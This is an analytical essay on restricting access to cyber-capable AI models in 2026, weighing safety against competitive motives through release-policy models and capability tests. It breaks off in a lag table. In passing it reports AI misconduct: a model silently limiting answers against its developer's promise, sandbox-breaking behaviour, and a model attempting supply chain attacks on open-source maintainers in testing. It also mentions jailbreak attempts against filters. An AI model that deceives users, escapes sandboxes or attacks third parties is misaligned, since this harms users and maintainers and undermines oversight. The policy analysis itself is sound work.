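# Restricting access to cyber-capable AI models: safety measure or competitive strategy?

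## The restrictions and the two explanations for them

Restricted access means offering an AI model, or its full cyber functions, only to users whom the developer or a government has approved. Since April 2026, American developers have restricted access to their most cyber-capable models, which are general AI models that can find and exploit software flaws as well as skilled human specialists, or nearly so. In June 2026, the US government ordered one developer, Anthropic, to end foreign access to two such models. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce announced its own draft export controls. Export controls are government rules that ban the transfer of a technology to foreigners or require a license for it.

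People disagree about what drives the restrictions. An opinion column in the Indian newspaper Business Standard asked in July 2026 whether economic nationalism or a real security concern lay behind the tightening in both countries, and left the question open. People who see the restrictions as protection will judge them by how many flaws programmers fixed in the time gained, while those who see them as competition will judge them by how far behind the rivals are.

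### What a cyber-capable model does

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Finding vulnerabilities used to take expertise that few people had. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. These are a developer's claims about its own product, but the individual cases are easier to check than the total because the software's maintainers have patched them.

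Anthropic used "zero-day vulnerabilities" to mean flaws that the software's developers did not yet know about. In a narrower sense, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers are already exploiting when it becomes public, so the thousands that Anthropic found had not necessarily been used in attacks.

Attackers and defenders do largely the same work. A defender finds a suspected flaw in the code, writes an exploit to prove it is real, repairs the code and reruns the exploit to confirm that it fails. An attacker takes the same steps up to writing the exploit, then runs it on someone else's machine. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, described this as the dilemma at the heart of AI security. A filter often cannot distinguish a defender from an attacker by the request alone; it also needs information about who is asking and who owns the target. OpenAI's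 *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a scheme that addresses this problem by verifying users. OpenAI then relaxes its filters for tasks such as malware analysis and patch checking, but still blocks credential theft and attacks on third parties' systems.

Attackers also have a timing advantage, because an exploit works immediately but a fix protects users only after they install it. This is the reasoning behind a defender-first window, a period when only chosen defenders have the model.

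### Hosted models and open weights

A developer has more control over a model it hosts than over one whose weights it has published. With a hosted model, the user sends a request over the internet and the developer's computers produce the answer, so the developer can screen the request, log it, close the account or switch the model off for everybody. A developer that releases open weights publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download, run and modify. Users can then remove the safeguards on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

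Ding and Anderson explained in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (November 2026) that this is why open weights appeal to hackers. A developer of such models has to act before publication, either by removing offensive cyber material from the training data or by withholding the weights. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told them that removing such material balances cost and effectiveness well but cannot eliminate the risk.

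An attacker without access to one model may turn to a substitute, meaning any other model good enough for the same task, whether it was built, copied, stolen or released. The lead time is how long it takes a rival to get a substitute after the first model appears. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can shorten the lead time.

### The developers and the testers

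The three American companies that matter most here are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; and Google, which makes Gemini and was among the first organisations to receive Mythos Preview. Their Chinese counterparts are Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud group that makes the Qwen models; DeepSeek, a laboratory known for capable open-weight models; Moonshot, the start-up that makes Kimi; Tencent, a games and messaging company that makes the Hy models; and Z.ai, which makes GLM. In Russia the main developers are Sber, a state-controlled bank, and Yandex, a search company. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, are government bodies that test models.

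Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but never made it generally available. On 9 June it launched two successors, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which it says are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version and comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse. When they flag a request about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 has the cyber safeguards lifted and is available only to approved organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the same division. Anthropic kept it in the September upgrade to version 5.1, covered in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and in the November upgrade to version 5.2, presented in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

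The public can already use the restricted model through a filter, so the restriction works only as well as the filter does. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or arranging requests that gets past the filter. According to Anthropic, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

OpenAI restricted access a little differently. It began vetting security users in February 2026 (TestingCatalog, 2026), two months before Mythos Preview appeared. A week after Mythos Preview was announced, OpenAI offered these users GPT-5.4-Cyber, which CyberScoop described as subject to strong identity checks. The next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, differs from the public GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing less, and OpenAI did not expect it to do better on every cyber test.

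### The main restrictions since September 2025

Exclusion by country predates all of these models. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported that firms based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran already had no access to Anthropic's commercial services in September 2025. That month the company extended the ban to their majority-owned subsidiaries abroad, as set out in its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The Decoder noted that the rule also covers Russian-controlled firms. The US government itself intervened in June 2026 with an order to Anthropic, which Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. Two weeks later the government partly eased the restrictions, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026),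 and made a request to OpenAI, which *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users* (2026) describes.

| Date | Restriction or change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September 2025 | Anthropic bars companies that firms from China and other unsupported regions majority-own | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber, its vetting scheme for security users | TestingCatalog |
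| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations only | Anthropic |
| 14 April 2026 | OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users only | CyberScoop |
| 7 May 2026 | OpenAI previews GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure | OpenAI |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small approved group | Axios |
| 12 June 2026 | The US Commerce Department orders Anthropic to end foreign access to both models | Chow |
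| 26 June 2026 | Washington lets Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" US firms | South China Morning Post |
| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to selected customers at the US government's request | *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users* |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 is back on general release; Mythos 5 stays with approved partners | Business Standard |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners | Axios |
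| 6 October 2026 | Anthropic introduces three tiers of access for vetted security users | Anthropic |
| October 2026 | China's Ministry of Commerce announces a draft export ban on AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure, government networks and military targets | Ding and Anderson |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 to the public; organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic |
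| By November 2026 | Tencent and Moonshot reduce their new models' offensive functions; Alibaba withholds the weights of its latest flagship | Ding and Anderson |

### The safety reading and the strategy reading

The safety explanation is that developers and governments restrict access to prevent harm and to give defenders time. Old software contains many more flaws than anyone has fixed, and a model that finds them quickly will help whoever has it. Other developers will have such models before long, so withholding the first one permanently would achieve little. But its developer can choose who gets it first, and it makes sense to start with the people who maintain important software. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepted this reasoning on the day of the announcement in a post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds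 necessary to me* (2026). Anthropic's release of Fable 5 also supports this explanation, because the company had said in April that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, and it did so with Fable 5 two months later.

On the strategy reading, developers restrict access to gain an advantage over rival firms or states, and proponents of this reading can quote the developers themselves. The same April announcement says that the US and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. The 2025 ownership rule cites military and intelligence use, but also the worry that Chinese-owned firms would use Claude to improve their own models and compete with American and allied companies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for technology sanctions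 on China. Danger can also be good publicity, and the column in Business Standard described the June order as excellent marketing for Anthropic. The strategy reading also extends beyond the US. Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards the cyber capabilities of Chinese models as strategic assets.

A restriction can be both a safety measure and a competitive strategy. In its announcement, Anthropic presents an American lead as part of the protection, arguing that a state that is behind in AI would be less able to defend itself. Readers who accept that premise will see little conflict between the two aims, but readers in Beijing, or in an allied capital without access, may see the restriction mainly as a way to preserve the American lead.

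The motive for a restriction can differ from its stated reason, and its effect can differ from both. The US government cited national security for the June order. Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026) pointed out that the order followed a dispute in which the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons. A second motive is therefore possible but unproven. Semafor also reported an open-source AI platform's argument that the order could help attackers, who tend to use open models anyway, while institutions lost defensive tools. If so, the order undermined its stated purpose, whatever the motive. Conversely, a developer may withhold a model purely from fear of harm and still give its chosen partners an advantage over their competitors.

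Outsiders can observe the effects of a restriction, such as sales, patches and when a rival has a substitute, but they mostly have to infer the motives from a company's conduct. Some conduct is irrelevant to both explanations. In June, for example, Anthropic also rationed Fable 5 on its subscription plans because it was unsure it would have enough computing capacity.

### Six tests

Choosing between the two explanations is less arbitrary if one decides beforehand what each predicts. Six questions help: whom a restriction excludes, which functions it withholds, what the party imposing it gives up, whether outsiders are allowed to check the danger, whether defenders get help, and what happens when a rival catches up.

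The first difference between the two explanations is who should be excluded. Restrictions meant to prevent harm should exclude people according to the risk that they will misuse the model, which means turning away unverified Americans and admitting reliable defenders abroad. Restrictions meant to gain an advantage should exclude competitors and firms from rival states, however harmless the individual applicant. Both explanations predict the exclusion of Chinese firms, because American officials and companies regard China both as a competitor and as a source of state-backed hacking. The treatment of a bank in an allied country or a competing American laboratory is therefore better evidence. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Google, a competitor, which would be unexpected under a purely commercial strategy, although Google also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business.

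The safety explanation predicts that the developer will withhold only the functions that do the damage and sell the rest. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) fits this prediction, since it lists exploit generation and penetration testing (mock attacks on a system) among the tasks that Fable 5.2 blocks. The strategy explanation predicts that the developer will also withhold whatever helps a rival build a competing model. Fable 5's distillation filter fits that, though Anthropic gave a safety reason for it, that someone could release a copy without the safeguards. The company had promised to tell users whenever a filter intervened. It apologised within days of the launch because Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to suspected copiers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing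 the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, by the cyber-policy specialist Matthew Ferren (June 2026).

A company or government that restricts access because it sincerely fears harm should be willing to lose money over it, while one seeking commercial advantage should prefer restrictions that earn back what they cost. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible cost of the ownership rule in the hundreds of millions. A loss of that size counts against a simple profit motive, but the strategy explanation also includes national advantage, and a company that wanted its country to stay ahead might accept the loss. The Business Standard column applied the same reasoning to China, arguing that Beijing has used cheap models to extend its economic power, so a willingness to hold them back suggests that its security concerns are genuine.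 Some restrictions may cost little, however. By Anthropic's count, Fable 5's filters step in during fewer than 5% of sessions, which leaves the company nearly the whole product to sell.

If the danger is real, a company restricting its model gains by letting independent experts confirm it, since a warning helps only if people believe it. A company using the danger mostly as a pretext is better off being vague. Some secrecy is legitimate under either explanation, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. In April, Anthropic therefore published a cryptographic hash of many findings, a short fingerprint computed from the text. Nobody can reconstruct the text from the hash, but once the company reveals the details, anyone can verify that it has not altered them. Help Net Security reported that AISI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested the model behind Fable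 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Such testing is more than a pretext would require, though it still depends on the developer's permission.

If the restrictions are a safety measure, helping defenders is nearly the whole purpose, so people who maintain critical software should get cheap access, including volunteers who will never be large customers. If they are a competitive strategy, access should go to valuable customers and allies, and any repairs are a by-product. Anthropic promised its partners up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The donations are better evidence for the safety reading, since credits also draw users to the product. In an essay reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, Ferren set a more demanding standard, arguing that as many defenders as possible should have these tools even if some attackers get them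 too. By that standard, a well-intentioned restriction can still fail defenders, so a poor result on this test is better evidence of a restriction's effect than of its motive.

The hardest test to interpret is what happens after a rival releases an equivalent model, because both explanations predict some loosening. Withholding the first model then protects few people and loses sales, since attackers and customers can both use the substitute. The explanations should differ on who gets access and when. A firm or state concerned with safety would give defenders access first, wherever they live, and would welcome a rival's decision to restrict its own model. It would base the timing of general release on the state of its safeguards rather than the competitor's launch date. A firm seeking advantage would release its model in response to the competitor's launch. A state seeking advantage would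 keep excluding the rival country's firms after this had stopped protecting people, and would look for another way to slow them down, such as limiting their supply of chips.

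## Theory: whom a restriction delays

Withholding a model protects people from an attacker only until that attacker gets a substitute, and some attackers have to wait much longer than others. A foreign intelligence agency can steal a model, distil it or build its own, whereas a petty criminal waits for one that is free to download. Defenders also differ in how long they have to wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) expresses these differences in equations and uses them to compare how different ways of releasing an AI model affect social welfare.

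### Who gets a substitute first

Commey distinguishes three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for substitutes when a developer restricts a model. Distributed defenders are the many maintainers and organisations that look after software, often with little money. Opportunistic attackers act only when a capable tool is cheap and easy to get.

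In Commey's model, adversaries and defenders under a restriction obtain substitutes at constant yearly rates, λ_S and λ_D respectively. At rate λ, the average wait is 1/λ years and the probability of having a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). The baseline rates are λ_S = 0.95 and λ_D = 0.70, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Commey chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

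Proposition 1 gives the total time that each group can expect to spend with the capability despite the restriction, with later years counting for less. If ρ is the discount rate, this total is

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

The expression grows with λ, so a restriction gives adversaries more discounted access than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. At Commey's baseline of ρ = 0.35, immediate release would give each group 2.86 discounted years of access. The restriction reduces this to 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, so defenders lose slightly more.

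Proposition 2 compares the groups at a fixed date. If having the model is worth q to a group, releasing it raises the group's expected capability at time t by

ΔC = q × e^(−λt)

which is q multiplied by the probability that the group would still have been without a substitute. After one year at the baseline rates, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders already have one. Release therefore adds 0.39q for adversaries and 0.50q for defenders, who gain more because more of them were still waiting.

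That comparison assumes the model is equally useful to both sides. With these rates and a one-year horizon, defenders still gain more as long as the model is at least 78% as useful to them as to adversaries. The result also reverses if defenders are the faster group. In one of Commey's counterexamples, with λ_S = 0.2 and λ_D = 1.5, release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversary as to the defender. Which case is realistic depends partly on who counts as a defender, since a volunteer who maintains a small software library can't build a substitute the way Google can.

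Opportunistic attackers are the main reason to restrict a model. They have almost no other route to the capability, so their λ is close to zero and release gives them nearly the full q. In the one-year example, defenders gain only 0.11q more than sophisticated adversaries do. Suppose a unit of capability lets a sophisticated adversary do as much harm as it lets a defender prevent. Opportunists then cancel the advantage of release if they do only about a ninth as much harm per unit. A developer who defends a restriction by saying it keeps a model from Chinese intelligence is therefore using a weaker argument than one based on opportunists, who would never have built or stolen such a model.

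### Four release policies

Commey compares four policies in a fuller version of the model, which also includes the wider benefits of access, the friction that safeguards cause for legitimate users, and the losses from being unable to recall open weights. The comparison covers a baseline case and 2,048 other combinations of thirteen inputs.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline (higher is better) | Share of the 2,048 combinations in which it is best |
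|---|---|---|
| Controlled access: the developer hosts the model or approves its users | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate open weights with removable safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Immediate open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Each policy is best under some conditions. Controlled access is best when opportunistic misuse is severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes. A window works well when misuse is fairly high but broad defensive access is still valuable. At moderate misuse, immediate release with safeguards is better, because casual attackers often leave the safeguards in place even though experts can remove them. When there is hardly any misuse to deter, the safeguards mostly hinder legitimate use.

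The percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. The changes across each range are more informative. The share for controlled access falls from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of the range for adversary substitution to 12.9% in the fastest, and it rises from 2.5% in the lowest quarter for opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest. In this model, the case for control therefore depends more on the number of casual attackers than on how quickly states catch up.

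Faster substitution by adversaries always weakens the case for restricting access. In a simplified version of the model, Commey proves that broad release can become better than control once λ_S passes a threshold, although there may be no such threshold if misuse is severe. If an adversary already has a substitute, withholding the model has no effect on that adversary. The developer then has to justify withholding it by weighing the opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses this avoids against what defenders lose.

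These policies only partly match the American restrictions. "Public release" in Commey's model means open weights, but Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, is hosted. Commey would class that as controlled access, but in the baseline, controlled access has only 18% of the defensive reach of open weights, which seems low for a product anyone can buy. We can therefore infer little about Fable 5 from the welfare figures, though the reasoning about substitutes still applies to it.

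### Whether a defender-first window works

A window gives defenders a real head start only if they finish deploying their protection before an adversary gets a substitute and before the window closes. Let μ be the yearly rate at which the chosen defenders finish, and τ the length of the window in years. The probability density for finishing at time t is μe^(−μt), and the probability that the adversary still has no substitute then is e^(−λ_S t). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives

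P = ∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) e^(−λ_S t) dt = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The first factor is the probability that defenders would beat the adversary if the window never closed. The second accounts for the deadline.

If defenders need six months on average (μ = 2) and the window lasts six months, the probability of success is 52% at Commey's baseline of λ_S = 0.95. It falls to 42% if λ_S is 2.18, which means the adversary waits 5.5 months on average. These inputs are illustrative. Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5, and 5.5 months is the middle of the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI reported for open-weight models in July 2026. That lag may differ from the time an attacker takes to get and use such a model.

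By the same formula, with λ_S at 2.18, doubling the six-month window to a year raises the probability from 42% to only 47%, and even an endless window would not raise it past 48%. Doubling the defenders' speed while keeping the six-month window raises it to 62%. Helping defenders write and install patches faster would therefore do more than holding the model back longer. Some evidence suggests that early access speeds up the writing of patches. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that firms with Mythos Preview roughly doubled the hidden flaws they removed, relative to the excluded Chinese and Russian firms.

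*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the timing in more detail. In the model, a laboratory commits to a window, after which a defender and an attacker race over the same flaws in weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, then build, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker needs only an exploit, and can also get one by comparing the patched software with the old version.

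Because the defender has more steps, giving both sides a better model does not help the defender much. When both moved from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses hardly changed. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had only the preceding model, Claude Opus 4.6, the frequency was 0.26. Having a better model than the attacker protected the defender, and neither releasing a model publicly nor withholding it from everyone creates that advantage.

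For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculated a best window of 24 weeks, but this number deserves little weight. It applies to a game with two flaws, whereas Anthropic reported thousands, and with one flaw the best window is 12 weeks. The researchers also picked the penalty for delay themselves, since no public data show what it should be. Their estimates of what each AI model can do came from another AI model, GPT-5.1, which played five security experts and estimated success rates from benchmark results. Across the range of those estimates, some window was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations, so the finding that a window is better than none is more reliable than the estimate of its length.

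Landolt and colleagues also leave competition between laboratories to future work. They assume the attacker gets the new model only when the laboratory releases it, so no rival can shorten the window. This omission matters under Commey's rates, which give an adversary with an average wait of 5.5 months a 63% chance of finding a substitute before the 168 days are over. Even at Commey's slower baseline rate, the chance is 35%.

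### Constant rates, independent actors and all-or-nothing access

A constant rate means that an adversary who has waited a year is no closer to a substitute than one who started yesterday. That may be reasonable for theft, which can happen at any time, but it poorly describes a rival laboratory that needs several months to train a comparable model. If the substitute arrives exactly 5.5 months after the original, instead of at a random time with that average, the six-month window has a 60% chance of working rather than 42%. The formula is therefore probably too pessimistic for attackers who are waiting for the next open-weight model. It is too optimistic in another respect, since defenders cannot test and install a patch on the first day either.

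Commey also assumes that adversaries and defenders get their substitutes independently of each other. But one laboratory can supply both groups at the same time by publishing open weights. The restriction then delays both equally, which in theory removes the adversaries' advantage in Proposition 1. However, both groups also need the hardware to run the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for its open-weight Kimi K3. An intelligence agency can afford these more easily than a small hospital, so adversaries may regain their advantage.

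Independence also fails if restrictions make rivals try harder. Commey lets each group choose how much effort to spend on finding a substitute, but that effort does not depend on how strict the restriction is. A government that loses access to the best foreign models has an obvious reason to pay for its own. If it does so, the restriction raises λ_S, and calculations that treat λ_S as fixed will overstate the delay.

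The third assumption is that a group either has an adequate substitute or has nothing. A weaker model may be good enough to find flaws in code but unable to break into a network unaided, so the same restriction can delay one kind of attack by a year and another not at all. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) similarly argues that restricting particular models delays particular chains of exploits in particular products, but causes less delay at the broader level at which politicians debate restrictions. Commey's rates are best read as applying to one task at a time, because a single lead time for "cyber capability" would average over tasks with very different lead times.

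### Three access schemes

Developers can also restrict access by degrees. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report by Ee, Covino, Labrador and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed ways to do this before Mythos Preview existed. It calls the idea differential access, which means deciding who can use a model's cyber functions so that defenders gain more than attackers. The report describes three schemes, with stricter ones for more dangerous models.

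Promote Access is for models with modest capabilities. The developer opens the model to everyone, possibly as open weights, and uses early access or financial incentives to encourage defenders to adopt it. Ee and colleagues also suggest this approach for stronger models once open models match them, because restriction then achieves little and defenders need the tools. This agrees with Commey's result for an adversary who already has a substitute.

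Manage Access sorts users into tiers. Makers of operating systems and large security vendors might get the full model with few safeguards, while independent researchers could use it to write a test exploit but not to plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary product with its filters on. OpenAI's vetting scheme works roughly like this, as does Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) favours exploring this middle ground because a fully closed model limits the defensive benefit to those the vendor chooses. It notes that OpenAI has described expanding its scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

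Deny by Default reserves a model for a handful of defenders. Ee and colleagues would use it only for extreme cases, such as a system that gives low-skilled hackers the abilities of a state. They would still look for some defenders who can use the model safely, because a total ban would leave everyone unprepared if an adversary stole the model or built an equivalent. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview resembles Deny by Default.

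The stricter schemes favour organisations that are already secure. Ee and colleagues would choose defenders by how well they can protect and use the model, and by how much others depend on them. Attackers target water utilities and schools, but these often fail the first criterion, so Ee and colleagues want developers to prioritise suppliers whose work protects such users indirectly. Neither criterion is nationality, so excluding every Chinese-owned firm would need a further reason.

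### When a developer holds back

So far the question has been which policy is best for society, but a company decides by its own payoff. Commey writes it as U = π − χJ, where π is the company's profit, J is the harm that follows from its policy, and χ is the share of that harm which the company counts as its own cost. A company prefers holding back when U is higher that way, and rearranging the terms gives a simple condition:

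π(release) − π(hold back) < χ × [J(release) − J(hold back)]

In words, the profit forgone must be smaller than χ times the harm avoided.

Take a developer that would earn $100 million by releasing a model and $60 million by restricting it, so that restraint costs $40 million. Release would cause $500 million of additional harm, and the developer counts 10% of it. Ten per cent of $500 million is $50 million, which is more than $40 million, so the developer holds back. Then a rival releases an equivalent. Most attackers can now use the rival's model, and the harm that the first developer can still prevent shrinks to $150 million. Its share of that is $15 million, less than the $40 million it gives up, and restraint ends. (All of these figures are invented. In reality the profit forgone would change too, since a competing product takes customers but also lowers prices.)

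The developer in this example cared about harm as much after the rival's release as before it, so loosening the restriction at that point is hard to interpret. A developer that counted all of the harm would have kept the restriction, because $150 million is still more than $40 million, but an observer would need to know the size of the remaining harm to tell the two developers apart.

A company that gives up $40 million to prevent $500 million of harm must count at least 8% of that harm in its decision, provided it has no other motive. But it may fear lawsuits or regulation, which raise χ even if the company doesn't care about the harm itself, or it may want its country to stay ahead, which the equation leaves out.

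If holding back is itself profitable, the left side of the condition is negative and a company restricts access even when χ is zero, so observers cannot infer its motive from its restraint. This is a realistic possibility. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription income, usage data and control over the products that others build on the model, and that a company which collects those gains may restrict more than is good for society. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) models firms' commercial decisions and finds that a firm is more likely to keep its model closed when it has a larger lead in quality over the open alternatives.

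A race can produce the same behaviour. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) assumes that the winner takes everything, so each developer cares about its distance from its best rival. Publishing a model brings the developer outside help, such as bug fixes and recruits, but rivals can learn from it too. A developer therefore publishes its model only if it gains more than its best rival does. Developers far behind have more reason to publish, because the leaders learn little from them. The theory leaves out misuse, yet it predicts closed models at the front of the race and open ones further back. The fact that American leaders withhold their weights while many Chinese laboratories publish theirs is therefore no evidence about how much either side worries about hackers.

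One developer's restraint may also achieve little if the others carry on. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models this for the pace of research rather than access. In the model, when one laboratory cuts the share it devotes to research from 50% to almost nothing, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls 27% as much as it would under a common rule. Rivals can also restrain each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a game between two firms that both profit from speed but share an interest in avoiding disaster.

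Under the invented figures above, two identical developers that each have the model could either both hold it back or both release it. If one holds back, the other can prevent $500 million of harm by doing the same, so it does, and they need no formal agreement. If one releases, the other can prevent only $150 million of harm by holding back, so it releases too. Adding a third developer that ignores the harm is enough to make two developers that were holding back release the model.

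## Model tests: how far behind the rivals are

Commey had to assume how long rivals take to get a substitute, but testers can estimate the American lead by giving American and Chinese models the same tasks. If a Chinese model released in June does as well as an American one released in February, the Chinese model is four months behind. The gap is smallest when models only have to recognise or reproduce a flaw, and usually wider when they have to turn it into a working attack or carry an attack through a whole network.

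### How testers measure hacking skill

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a deliberate weakness, and the model has to exploit that weakness to retrieve the flag. AISI sorts its exercises into four levels. The easiest suit someone with a technical job but little security knowledge, and the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. Each exercise tests only one of the many skills that a real attack combines.

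For that reason AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to plan and complete a whole attack. The most relevant here is "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and testers count the steps it completes, so a failed attack still gets a score.

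In a third kind of test, the model gets a known flaw and has to build an exploit for it. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable program and the patch that repairs it. The score reflects how many of 16 capabilities the exploit achieves, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. A high score does not show that the model could have found the flaw itself.

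### What the American models can do

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the cyber range The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10.

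Another American company, OpenAI, caught up with the first of these results almost immediately. Its GPT-5.5, also released in April, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that in AISI's testing, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert exercises and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The two models differed more clearly at building exploits. The scores below come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which used ExploitBench and a set of difficult capture-the-flag exercises.

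| Model | ExploitBench | Capture-the-flag exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, open weights) | 21.4% | 39.3% |

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains why people disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was special. Some testers had used an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, and several older tests were too easy to separate the two models. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests and estimated that the released version was seven months ahead of the trend. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so the existence of a lead is more certain than its size. Mythos Preview also beat GPT-5.5 in a second exploit test, cited in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, exploiting 157 of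 898 flaws to GPT-5.5's 120.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is stronger still. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm working with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* places the model at the company's "Critical" level, which OpenAI defines as the ability to find unknown flaws and develop new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

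Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, but that score exaggerates its lead. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the score combines five attempts at each flaw, and that OpenAI warned the model might remember old flaws from its training. Astra scored 39% on a version of the test rebuilt without historical flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The new flaws may be harder, but a perfect score on public, years-old bugs is a poor guide to how well a model handles new ones.

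### The gap in months

The most careful public estimate of the lag is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 capture-the-flag exercises, with five attempts at each. It also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones. It then looked for the American model with the most similar results and compared release dates.

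| Chinese model | Test | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Exercises | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
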